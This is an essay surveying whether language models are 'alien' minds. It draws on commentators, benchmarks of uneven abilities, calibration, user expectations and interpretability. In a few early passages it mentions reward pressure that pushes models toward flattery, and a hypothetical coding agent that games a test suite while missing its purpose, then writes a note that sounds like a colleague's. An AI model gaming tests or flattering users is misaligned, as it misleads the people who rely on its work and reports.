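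In a later post, *The space of minds*, Karpathy compares the pressures that shape animals and language models. Natural selection gave animals bodies to protect, strong drives for status and reproduction, and a large capacity for dealing with one another. Pretraining instead rewards language models for imitating whatever part of the training text is relevant, and reinforcement learning rewards them for working out what a task's scoring requires. Companies also compare versions of a model by how many people use them each day, which favours flattery. Karpathy adds that animals have to cope with many different tasks, since failing at one can be fatal, whereas a model that can't count the letters in a word survives. He therefore expects models to have more uneven abilities than animals.

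This account is useful because each pressure leads to a prediction. An engineer can use it to guess that a coding agent may pass a test suite while missing its purpose, and that a model may praise a bad design. But people also imitate, game tests and flatter at work and at school. If Karpathy is right about the pressures, each of a model's faults may be quite human and only the mixture alien. Models also seem more uneven than animals partly because of who sets the tasks. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, and if we had chosen our list of basic skills with computers in mind, human abilities would look very uneven.

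Pachocki makes the broadest of these statements. He regards a model's intelligence as the product of repeating a simple optimization step an enormous number of times, and says that no description we can fully understand captures its overall behaviour. He attributes part of the unevenness in models' abilities to current methods, which improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure, and part to companies' choices about where to direct their effort. OpenAI, for example, believes it could make its models better at mathematical research, but gives priority to automating AI research and alignment work. A model's strange profile of abilities therefore partly reflects its developer's plans, and may change if those plans change.

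In *Import AI 443*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, applies the word "alien" to large groups of AI agents. He expects much of the internet to become like Moltbook, a website where AI agents talk to one another. He predicts that people will come across "a hundred thousand aliens" who share concepts that humans don't know and trade in currencies designed for agents. Such groups might develop unfamiliar habits even if each agent on its own behaved much like a person.

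The statements differ a good deal in what they commit their authors to:

| | Origin | Abilities | Errors | Workings | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sejnowski | asserted | implied | – | – | – |
| Karpathy | asserted | asserted | implied | asserted | implied |
| Pachocki | asserted | asserted | – | implied | asserted as a risk |
| Clark | – | – | – | asserted | implied |

Pattern of error, the sense that would help a code reviewer most, gets the least attention.

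### The argument from origin

Sejnowski, Karpathy and Pachocki all start from the way developers make models, and Pachocki draws the inference most explicitly:

1. The process that made the model is fundamentally different from the process that makes human minds.
2. The way a mind extends its abilities and principles to new cases depends on the process that made it.
3. So we can't assume that a model extends its abilities and principles to new cases as people do.

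This conclusion follows, but it only removes a reason for confidence that a model extends its abilities as people do. Readers can easily mistake it for the stronger conclusion that a model does *not* extend them that way. That would require the second step to say that different processes always produce different results, which is false. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although the two kinds of eye evolved separately and their last common ancestor had at most simple light-sensitive patches. Karpathy suggests that ghosts may stand to animals as planes do to birds, and this comparison supports both sides. Planes and birds have very different origins, yet both need wings because both have to deal with air, while only birds can land on a twig.

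Language models also have a special reason to end up resembling people, which is that pretraining rewards them for it. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then decide which was the person. This table shows how often they chose the system:

| System | Chosen as the human |
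|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a prompt to adopt a human-like persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the same prompt | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, as a baseline | 21% |

Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people. A perfect imitation would have been picked about half the time, so participants did notice some difference, but they took it as a sign of humanity. An alien origin evidently doesn't prevent human-like behaviour. But the experiment covers only short conversations, and models learn from an enormous amount of casual conversation written by people. It provides little evidence about how a model will behave during a long technical task, such as spending hours repairing a database.

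Other evidence supports the modest conclusion. Millière and Buckner discuss tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know and believe. Kosinski gave GPT-3 a standard child psychology question about a character with a false belief, and found that it did about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman then made small changes to such questions. The answers still depended on someone's false belief, but performance became much worse. GPT-3 is very old by now, and current models may well handle the altered questions, but the lesson about testing still applies. A test designed for people relies on assumptions about how people arrive at their answers. A driving test includes only a few manoeuvres, and it works because people who can do those can nearly always do the rest. Nobody has shown the same for a system with a different origin, so we can infer less from a good score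 about how it will do on tasks that weren't tested.

The second step is also weak because nobody knows enough about the process to say which abilities will carry over. Pachocki admits that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalize, and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. An engineer therefore can't conclude from a model's origin that it will fail at a particular task, only that the task is worth testing.

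The argument probably also applies more strongly to some kinds of work than to others. Where a model has learned mainly by imitating people, as with letters and summaries, training has made its output more like ours. Reinforcement learning with a checker doesn't do this, because it rewards only the result. If the argument is sound, we should expect the least human-like behaviour in coding, mathematics and long agentic tasks, where this kind of training plays a large part.

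### Whether "alien" excuses every failure

Someone who believes that a language model is an alien intelligence can always explain its test results. They can attribute a good result to the model's impressive intelligence, and a bad one to a test that was unfair because the model has a different kind of intelligence. If no result could count against the description, it would be useless for prediction.

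Millière and Buckner examine a version of this problem that long predates language models. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky distinguish competence, meaning what a speaker knows, from performance, meaning what the speaker actually says, so they can attribute a garbled sentence to a lapse of memory rather than faulty grammar. Millière and Buckner accept that the same distinction may apply to models, since a model can score well without having the ability a test is supposed to measure, or make errors despite having it. But they insist that anyone who attributes a failure to a limit on performance needs independent evidence for that limit, because otherwise people can use such explanations to defend any theory against contrary evidence.

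Calling a model alien is an especially weak excuse for its errors in linguistic tasks. A chess program can make a move that looks bizarre to grandmasters and still win under the rules of chess. But the only standard of correctness in a language is the practice of its speakers, so there is no alien standard by which a model's mistranslation of a contract clause comes out right. People who say that the model has its own way of understanding English would have to explain what would then count as getting English wrong.

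This is a good objection to using "alien" as an explanation after the fact, but it has less force against someone who says in advance what would count as a mistake and why they expect one. Karpathy's example of letter counting shows how. Some models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", possibly because the word reaches them as a few tokens rather than ten separate letters. If that explanation is right, the errors should become much rarer when the user puts a space between the letters. If they don't, the explanation is wrong, and calling the model alien doesn't change that. Each of the tests for the five senses also has a possible result that would count against the claim.

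Engineers can judge a language model's work by the same standard of correctness they apply to a person's. A database migration that loses customer records has failed, whether a person or a model wrote it. In engineering, "alien" can sensibly describe where a model's failures occur and what they look like, but people still decide what counts as a failure.

### Libraries and markets instead of minds

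Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject the alien view more completely in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), because they deny that a model is an individual mind of any kind. They compare large models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use information that others have gathered, and to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense and reorganize it. The price of flour, for example, summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, so a baker can act on it without understanding wheat farming. In their view, a model summarizes written culture in a similar way, and a person who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

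Farrell and colleagues contrast large models with intelligent agents such as people and other animals, which perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. They argue that large models only sample from a summary of what people have written, and have no conception of truth and falsity. In their view, people see a mind in a chatbot because stories have accustomed them to characters who don't exist, and the chatbot is a successor to characters like Peter Rabbit. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in *AI as Social Technology* in 2026, calling it a "category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

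If they are right, the term "alien mind" is wrong on both counts, because a language model is neither foreign nor a mind. Their case against "foreign" is the stronger one, and Karpathy largely concedes it. He calls his ghosts "muddled by humanity", and notes that people wrote the pretraining text, prepared the fine-tuning examples and adjusted the mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. He describes language models as humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but adds that the contact is confusing because the models have digested so many human artifacts, which is why he looked for another name. Sejnowski's visitor from space would have had a language and a history before it met us, whereas nearly everything a language model starts with came from people.

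The case against "mind" looks weaker at the end of 2026 than it did in March 2025. A coding agent that revises its code after a failed test acts on the world and revises a picture of it, in a limited way. Farrell and colleagues allowed that artificial systems might one day have such capacities, but denied that larger models and more data would be enough. They may still be right, because much of agents' progress has come from reinforcement learning and the harness around the model. Most agents also still get their goals from people.

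Much like people who call a model autocomplete, Farrell and colleagues predict that it will be most accurate in situations that are common in its training data. The agents that kept misreading nanochat fit this prediction well, but the disproof of Erdős's conjecture doesn't, unless "situations" is read loosely enough to include general methods of proof.

Someone who accepts the whole argument could still agree with much of the alien view. Markets have no minds, yet they take account of more information than any trader has and fail in ways that no individual trader would. Farrell and colleagues mention that central banks reduced the economy to a few important variables and paid little attention to growing instability in housing before the 2008 crisis. A language model could likewise have strengths and weaknesses that are hard to predict from those of humans, without having a mind. The argument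 would mainly rule out alien goals, since a library has no goals. Farrell and colleagues also point out that people had to build safeguards around earlier technologies, such as peer review for print and deposit insurance for banking, and that this took sustained effort.

Karpathy leaves open whether models will stay as close to their human sources as they are now. He thinks further training could make them more like animals or less like them. Imitation and reward may affect different parts of the same piece of work. For example, a coding agent could make a program pass its tests in a way no programmer would have considered, then describe the change in a note that reads as if a colleague had written it.

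## How uneven the models' abilities are, and why people misjudge them

People may mean any of five things when they call a language model alien. The easiest to measure is jaggedness, an unusual profile of abilities.

### Near-perfect physics and failed freelance jobs

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but physicists from neighbouring specialties would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with access to the web, solved 49 of the 50 for under $3 each on average. The researchers initially marked several other answers wrong, until the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Without the web, it solved 46 and wrongly dismissed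 two problems as impossible. The researchers ran each agent only once, so a repeat might change the scores by a problem or two.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects. An agent succeeds if its work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. In the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about half that. Two of the rows below come from Humanity's First Exam, a test of elementary questions.

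| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval, with web access | 98% | 92% |
| Humanity's First Exam, single try | 97% | 91% |
| Humanity's First Exam, right every time | 83% | 63% |
| Remote Labor Index | about 21% | about 21% |

These percentages aren't on the same scale, since each test defines success differently. But their order is strange by human standards, because many people make a living from freelance work and very few could solve even one of the physics problems.

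The physics problems are more precisely stated than most freelance briefs, which may explain part of the difference. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist adapts known techniques to a new case. In their experience, which they say they can't quantify, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a more tractable question when the first proves too hard.

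Results also vary within physics. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on two kinds of problem. The models solved 49% to 68% of the problems that asked them to derive a published result. They solved 19% to 74% of those that changed the theoretical conditions and asked what followed, which they had to answer without references. *PHYRD* grades the parts of each problem against a rubric, whereas Chandra and colleagues checked only the final answer, so a model that reached the right number by an incomplete argument would pass their test but fail *PHYRD*'s.

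A single employer can see equally large differences. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Both are ordinary work for an AI researcher, though the gap may be partly because monitoring tasks are shorter or simpler. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as great at watching tests, but at that rate they fail about one task in five, which still leaves a lot for people to check.

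### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models can answer easy questions consistently. It has 544 prompts that people can answer without special knowledge. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that have different names, order or layout but the same logic.

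The researchers had 18 models answer every prompt six times. If a model gets c of its n attempts right, its accuracy on a single try is c/n. The chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all right is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. A model that answers a prompt correctly five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%. With k = 4, its consistency score is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. To score a family, the researchers multiply the scores of its four prompts, which gives the chance that 16 answers in a row are right.

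The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the family score. The difference is larger for lower-ranked models. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries, but 29 points behind on the family score.

The family score is a harsh measure, because a model that was right 99% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time. At 97%, roughly the average single-try accuracy of the top five, random errors would leave a family score of about 61%. The top five's actual average family score is much higher, so their errors must be concentrated on certain prompts. Kelly and colleagues found that, across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed on all six attempts and half from prompts it got right only some of the time. Asking again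 can reveal only the second kind of error.

The variants test jaggedness directly. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four prompts, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right on every attempt. A model that lacked the underlying ability should usually fail all four. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had an average consistency score of 93.8% on a single prompt. If failures on the four prompts were unrelated, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The actual score was 80.5%, only slightly higher, so failing one version of a question did little to predict failing another.

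The exam does not represent everyday use. It includes only prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, and where a failure would look absurd to people. The absolute scores are therefore a poor measure of how often models fail at ordinary requests. But nearly all the models in the study came out after the prompts were finished, and they still failed some of them.

### Counting mugs and reading screenshots

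An AI judge classified about 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second judge from another company put the figure at 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects.

Extra reasoning hardly helped with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on vision. Written reasoning probably can't restore details that the network failed to pick out of the picture.

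Tools reduce some visual errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another visual benchmark, compared four models with and without an agent loop on 387 tasks. With the loop, cases of misjudged size, distance or fit fell from 137 to 105, but cases of a model mistaking overlap in a picture for alignment in space fell only from 102 to 101. An engineer whose agent checks a web page's layout from screenshots is relying on one of current models' weaker abilities.

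The questions that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the human participants were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%), while the models averaged 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematical ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to be more accurate in the categories where people were less accurate.

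The researchers' choice of prompts may exaggerate this result. To make a strong model fail at arithmetic, someone may have to write a long or fiddly question that is also hard for a person with only pen and paper, but an ordinary picture of overlapping keys may be enough to make it fail at vision. The correlation is good evidence that models don't share the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses on questions like these, but a random sample of everyday tasks could give a higher correlation.

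### A network that fails the easiest puzzle

A small, easily understood network shows how such uneven abilities arise. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained the same type of network that ChatGPT uses on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one gap until they are in order.

Bhatia turned each puzzle into a sentence in an invented language. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, including the gap. Each later token names the tile that slides next, and a full stop marks the solution. An ordinary algorithm solved a million random boards, and the network learned to predict the next token of those solutions.

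The network made exactly the same moves as the algorithm on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards. It solved two others by a different route and failed on two. It can't have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. Most observers would conclude that it knew how to solve the puzzle.

Then Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion. The network made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

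The explanation is in the training data. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million random boards will most likely include none. The network had almost certainly never started from an easy board. Every solution in its training data passes through a position one move from completion, but the network had encountered that position only after a long series of moves. The two situations look the same to a person because the tiles are in the same places, but the network receives very different sequences of tokens.

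Unlike a commercial model, Bhatia's network is tiny and only ever imitated one algorithm, and its developer could presumably fix the fault by adding some easy boards to the training data. The experiment shows that a network can be excellent at hard cases and useless at easy ones for an ordinary reason, but not that every strange failure of a large model has the same cause.

### What training covers and what it rewards

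Bhatia attributes the unevenness to what the training data cover. A model does well where its training included many similar cases and may do badly elsewhere, however easy the task looks to people. An engineer who knew what the data contained could have predicted the failures. Commercial developers rarely disclose what the data contain, and the data are too large to inspect, so users mostly discover the gaps when a model fails.

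Gaps in training data cause failures only if the model generalizes poorly across them. A six-year-old who had practised only on scrambled boards would still see that one tile was out of place. In The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". If Sutskever is right, developers can keep filling gaps and still leave models fragile wherever nobody has thought to add examples.

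Pachocki's explanation is that developers improve the abilities they can measure, and reinforcement learning needs a score. A program can easily check the final number in a physics calculation. It is harder to score whether a client will like a design or whether a maintainer would merge a code change, though FrontierCode 2.0 tries to grade the latter. This explanation fits the contrast between TheoPhysEval and the Remote Labor Index well.

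Ease of checking explains other results less well. A count of the mugs in a picture is as easy to check as a sum, yet models are much worse at counting objects. A program can also test whether serving code gives the right output and how fast it runs, but OpenAI's agents usually failed at writing it. Limited coverage in the training text may be a better explanation there, since companies keep much of their serving code private. Neither cause explains all of the models' strengths and weaknesses, so an engineer can use both to guess where a model will fail but should still test the guess.

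### The kiwi problem, then and now

People who doubt that models can reason often cite a problem about kiwis. Oliver picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, because small kiwis still count. A model that subtracts the five gets 185. According to The Yale Review, researchers at Apple added similar irrelevant details to simple word problems, and all the models they tested did substantially worse than on the originals.

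That result is about models that are now old. The results of Kelly and colleagues indicate that the strongest current models handle elementary text problems far better. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on their mathematical and algorithmic families, even though a family counts only if all 16 answers are right. But the same kind of error still occurs. In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the changed detail. These errors were less than 1% of all answers, but the rate on altered puzzles alone must be higher, since most of the prompts were of other kinds.

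Altering a question, as the kiwi problem does, is a good control experiment because it separates a model that works out the answer from one that recognizes the question. Mitchell gives the medical example of a network that learned to treat a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often do. A high score can't reveal this mistake, but testing the network on photographs with the rulers removed would. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition, and recommends adapting methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who also can't be assumed to reach an answer as an adult would.

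### Whether errors cluster

People have designed many safeguards around human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same job for too long, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that such measures may not work for language models. Human errors cluster. Someone who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong, will make more mistakes when tired, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. According to Schneier and Sanders, a model makes errors at seemingly random times, evenly across subjects, and with the same confidence as its correct answers. A business that wants a model's advice must check both that it understands what makes a product profitable and that it won't "forget what money is".

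Newer evidence contradicts the claim that the models' errors are evenly spread. The errors in Humanity's First Exam are mostly on visual problems, and models from different companies tend to fail on the same prompt. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. Bhatia's network also fails in one well-defined region, and its errors would look random only to someone who didn't know how it was trained.

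*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence that models' behaviour is not random. The researchers inferred a single underlying belief from a model's choices and used it to predict what the model would do under other instructions and in other domains. Weaker models' choices were noisy. Stronger models came closer to acting whenever the inferred belief passed a threshold, and predictions about them held up better in new settings. Stronger models' behaviour is therefore more regular than Schneier and Sanders suggest, although a model can act consistently on a false belief.

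But Schneier and Sanders are right on a smaller scale. An editor who finds one mistake in a colleague's calculus can check the neighbouring problems for more. That strategy would find little within the families of Humanity's First Exam, because failure on one variant only weakly predicts failure on the others. A reviewer can use the kind of task to decide how suspicious to be, but can't assume an answer is right because the one next to it is.

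The contrast between models and people has limits. The wording of a question changes people's answers in opinion polls, as it does models' answers, and a model's preference for familiar names may resemble the human habit of saying the first thing that comes to mind.

### Whether models admit ignorance

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record. Among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be right. In symbols,

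P(correct | confidence = c) = c

for every level c. Bhatia's network violates this badly on easy boards, where it was more than 97% confident in moves that lost the game. On ordinary boards, the same level of confidence would have been justified. So a good calibration record on one kind of task may not hold on another.

Large models sometimes express doubt when they are wrong, but how often varies by developer. In Humanity's First Exam, even Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on only 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The second judge found lower rates for all three but the same order.

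These figures don't show whether the hedges are useful, because Kelly and colleagues didn't count hedges on correct answers. Suppose a model is wrong 6% of the time and hedges on 39% of its wrong answers. If it also hedges on 39% of its right ones, a hedge is no evidence of error at all. If it hedges on only 2% of its right ones, the chance that a hedged answer is wrong is

0.06 × 0.39 / (0.06 × 0.39 + 0.94 × 0.02) ≈ 55%

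and a reviewer should read every hedged answer closely. But 3.8% of the answers without a hedge would still be wrong, so silence would lower the risk by only about a third.

People don't always admit ignorance either. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty. So the difference Schneier and Sanders describe between people and models is one of degree, and its size varies from model to model.

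### How people guess what a model can do

Nobody can test a model on everything, so people try it on a few tasks and guess the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. Let f be a model and x a question, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Before seeing the model at work, a person gives it a probability b(x | f) of getting x right. After seeing its answer to another question x′, the person gives it b(x | x′, f). The change in belief is

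Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

A standard benchmark uses a fixed mixture of questions, p(x), and reports the average

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

In real use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. If h(x | f) is the mixture they choose for model f, its performance in use is

Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

This formula implies that a model can perform worse in use than a weaker model, even though it can answer every question the weaker model answers and more.

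In Vafa and colleagues' example, the weaker model can do arithmetic and nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. They notice that the weaker model knows only arithmetic, so they give it only those 100 questions, and it gets them all right. They see the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, assume that it can do the simpler single-variable kind too, and give it all 300. It gets 200 right, so its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model.

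The user may still prefer the stronger model, since it produced twice as many right answers. If a right answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts m, the weaker model is worth 100 and the stronger one 200 − 100m. The stronger model is worse only if m is greater than 1, meaning that a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. This is why the harm from mistakes matters so much in the study.

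### What 19,000 judgements showed

To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues surveyed people online. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

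For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television comedy doesn't think this reveals anything about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to produce a change. The changes followed a pattern that BERT, an older and much smaller language model, was able to learn. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT would rate the first as more likely to do so about 81% of the time.

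Wrong answers influenced people more than right ones. BERT's estimates implied a 46% chance that a person would change their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour barely raised people's confidence in the model's chemistry, but a wrong answer damaged it. That inference is reasonable when judging people, because an adult who can't name colours probably can't do chemistry. But someone who applied it to Bhatia's network after seeing it fail the one-move board would wrongly conclude that it couldn't solve a scrambled one. People who dismiss a model after seeing it miscount some mugs may be making the same mistake.

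People can also become too confident in a model after seeing it succeed. Participants who saw Llama-2 solve a problem about saving and spending became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got a simple arithmetic question wrong. It also tracked one player's changing position in a story about a football match, then failed to track another player's in an almost identical story.

The researchers then tested how well eight models fitted people's expectations. For each pair, they scored the belief b against the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

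ℓ = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

A larger α puts more weight on the questions the model gets wrong, where a good prediction is a low b. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only above a certain level of confidence, α/(1 + α). The researchers rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. This table shows the result for the model with the best score at 50% and for one of the smallest:

| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Alpaca (7 billion parameters) |
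|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people use them for questions the models can't answer.

However, the reversal is small. At the 99% level, the score almost equals people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. On average, people gave both models a slightly over 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The main finding is that people greatly overestimated every model's chances on the questions it got wrong, and the difference between GPT-4 and the rest is minor. The researchers also didn't watch anyone use a model for real work. They used BERT's estimates of what people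 would believe, and participants saw only one answer from an unnamed model. A person who has worked with one model for months may judge it much better.

### The same mistake among researchers

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human participants. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested whether models that match people's moral judgements still match them when a scenario is worded differently. The models, including CENTAUR, did not do so consistently, although CENTAUR's developers had said it could predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. The paper concludes that there is no theoretical guarantee that a model that succeeds on one set of inputs will succeed on others.

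*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers who see a model answer like a person start to expect it to generalize like one. It cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared the models' predictions with people's answers for new scenarios. These researchers are trained to worry about this kind of inference, so even careful users can make the mistake.

Neither paper repeats the survey with current models, and the human generalization function may have changed since 2024 as people have become more familiar with language models. The results of Humanity's First Exam suggest that it could still be wrong in many cases. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts on which a failure would look absurd, and so would contradict people's expectations. Later models still failed some of these prompts.

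### People are uneven too

Defenders of the models can reply that people have strange gaps as well, and the human results in Humanity's First Exam support them. Individual participants got only 80% right on questions that Kelly and colleagues had judged easy. The researchers then removed the harder questions, keeping only those that at least three of four people could answer. Individuals' score on the original questions that remained was 91%. The best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, so they outperformed the average person on a test designed to expose the models' weaknesses, though nobody tested whether the same people would be right 16 times in a row.

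*HumanVQA* (2026) compared people and models on questions about pictures. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 items that people got right, while some models with older designs, which process the picture without reference to the question, missed around 300. Every model in the study also got between 32 and 71 items right that people missed.

People have gaps in their abilities too, so unevenness alone doesn't set models apart. But people have lifelong experience of human gaps, and have built job interviews, licences and double-checking around them. A hospital can predict that a surgeon will perform worse after a long shift. Few people have had more than a few years to learn the gaps of language models, and each new model may have different ones. Vafa and colleagues didn't measure how well participants predict other people's answers, so how much experience with people helps is unknown. It probably helps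 most with colleagues and familiar jobs, and less with strangers who have unusual skills.

Models also share more of their weaknesses than people do. A second accountant may notice a kind of error that the first overlooks, but even models from rival companies often fail on the same prompt.

### Whether the gaps are closing

Many of the gaps are closing quickly. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the freelance test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%. According to EconoTimes, between March and October 2026 OpenAI's agents went from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of those that would take four to eight.

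Abilities are also becoming more even, at least on Humanity's First Exam. The table gives family scores for two pairs of successive models:

| Model | Mathematical and algorithmic | Vision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | 31% | 40 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83% | 62% | 21 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 74% | 19 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

In both cases, the gap roughly halved from one model to the next. Any long-term plan that assumes models can't count objects in a picture will probably have to change soon.

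That doesn't mean models are becoming equally reliable at everything. The exam covers short questions with definite answers, which developers can easily train models on once they know about a weakness. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of agents by Rabanser and others, which found that consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. Engineers also hand over larger jobs as models improve, so they keep reaching the limits of what the models can do. Researchers have trouble keeping track of these limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

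As models improve, their remaining failures also become harder for users to notice. If a model fails on 2% of tasks of a certain kind, a user who tries 20 of them has a 67% chance of seeing no failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the user would need about 300 successes in a row on representative tasks. Few people test a model that many times before trusting it, and those who do may still have chosen unrepresentative tasks.

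## How far the models resemble people on the inside

A test score measures how often a model is right, not how it reached its answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that a person and a model can give the same answers by completely different means. To find out how a model reaches its answers, researchers have to look inside the network and alter what they find there, as they did with the Othello network.

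A model's internal workings could be alien because it follows procedures that people don't follow or uses concepts that people don't have. Researchers have found some unfamiliar procedures, but they haven't yet found a concept that people lack, although they would have trouble detecting one with most of their methods.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the rhyming experiment, works out 36 + 59 without writing down any steps. The researchers found that it uses neither a memorized table of sums nor the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

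Two pathways run in parallel. One estimates the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get something near 92. The other computes only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network then combines the two results. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the closest one to 92 is 95, so in this simplified picture the network still gets the right answer when its estimate is off by almost five.

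If the network works like this, some of its mistakes should look odd. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model whose estimate is too low could also get 85, but one whose estimate is too high would get 105, which nobody gets by forgetting to carry. A teacher who saw only the 85 would probably explain carrying again, which wouldn't fix a bad estimate.

People also memorize that 6 + 9 is 15 and often estimate a sum before working it out. More strangely, the model uses the same methods where few people would think of doing arithmetic. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" becomes active when the model completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to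 1998.

### Asking the model how it did it

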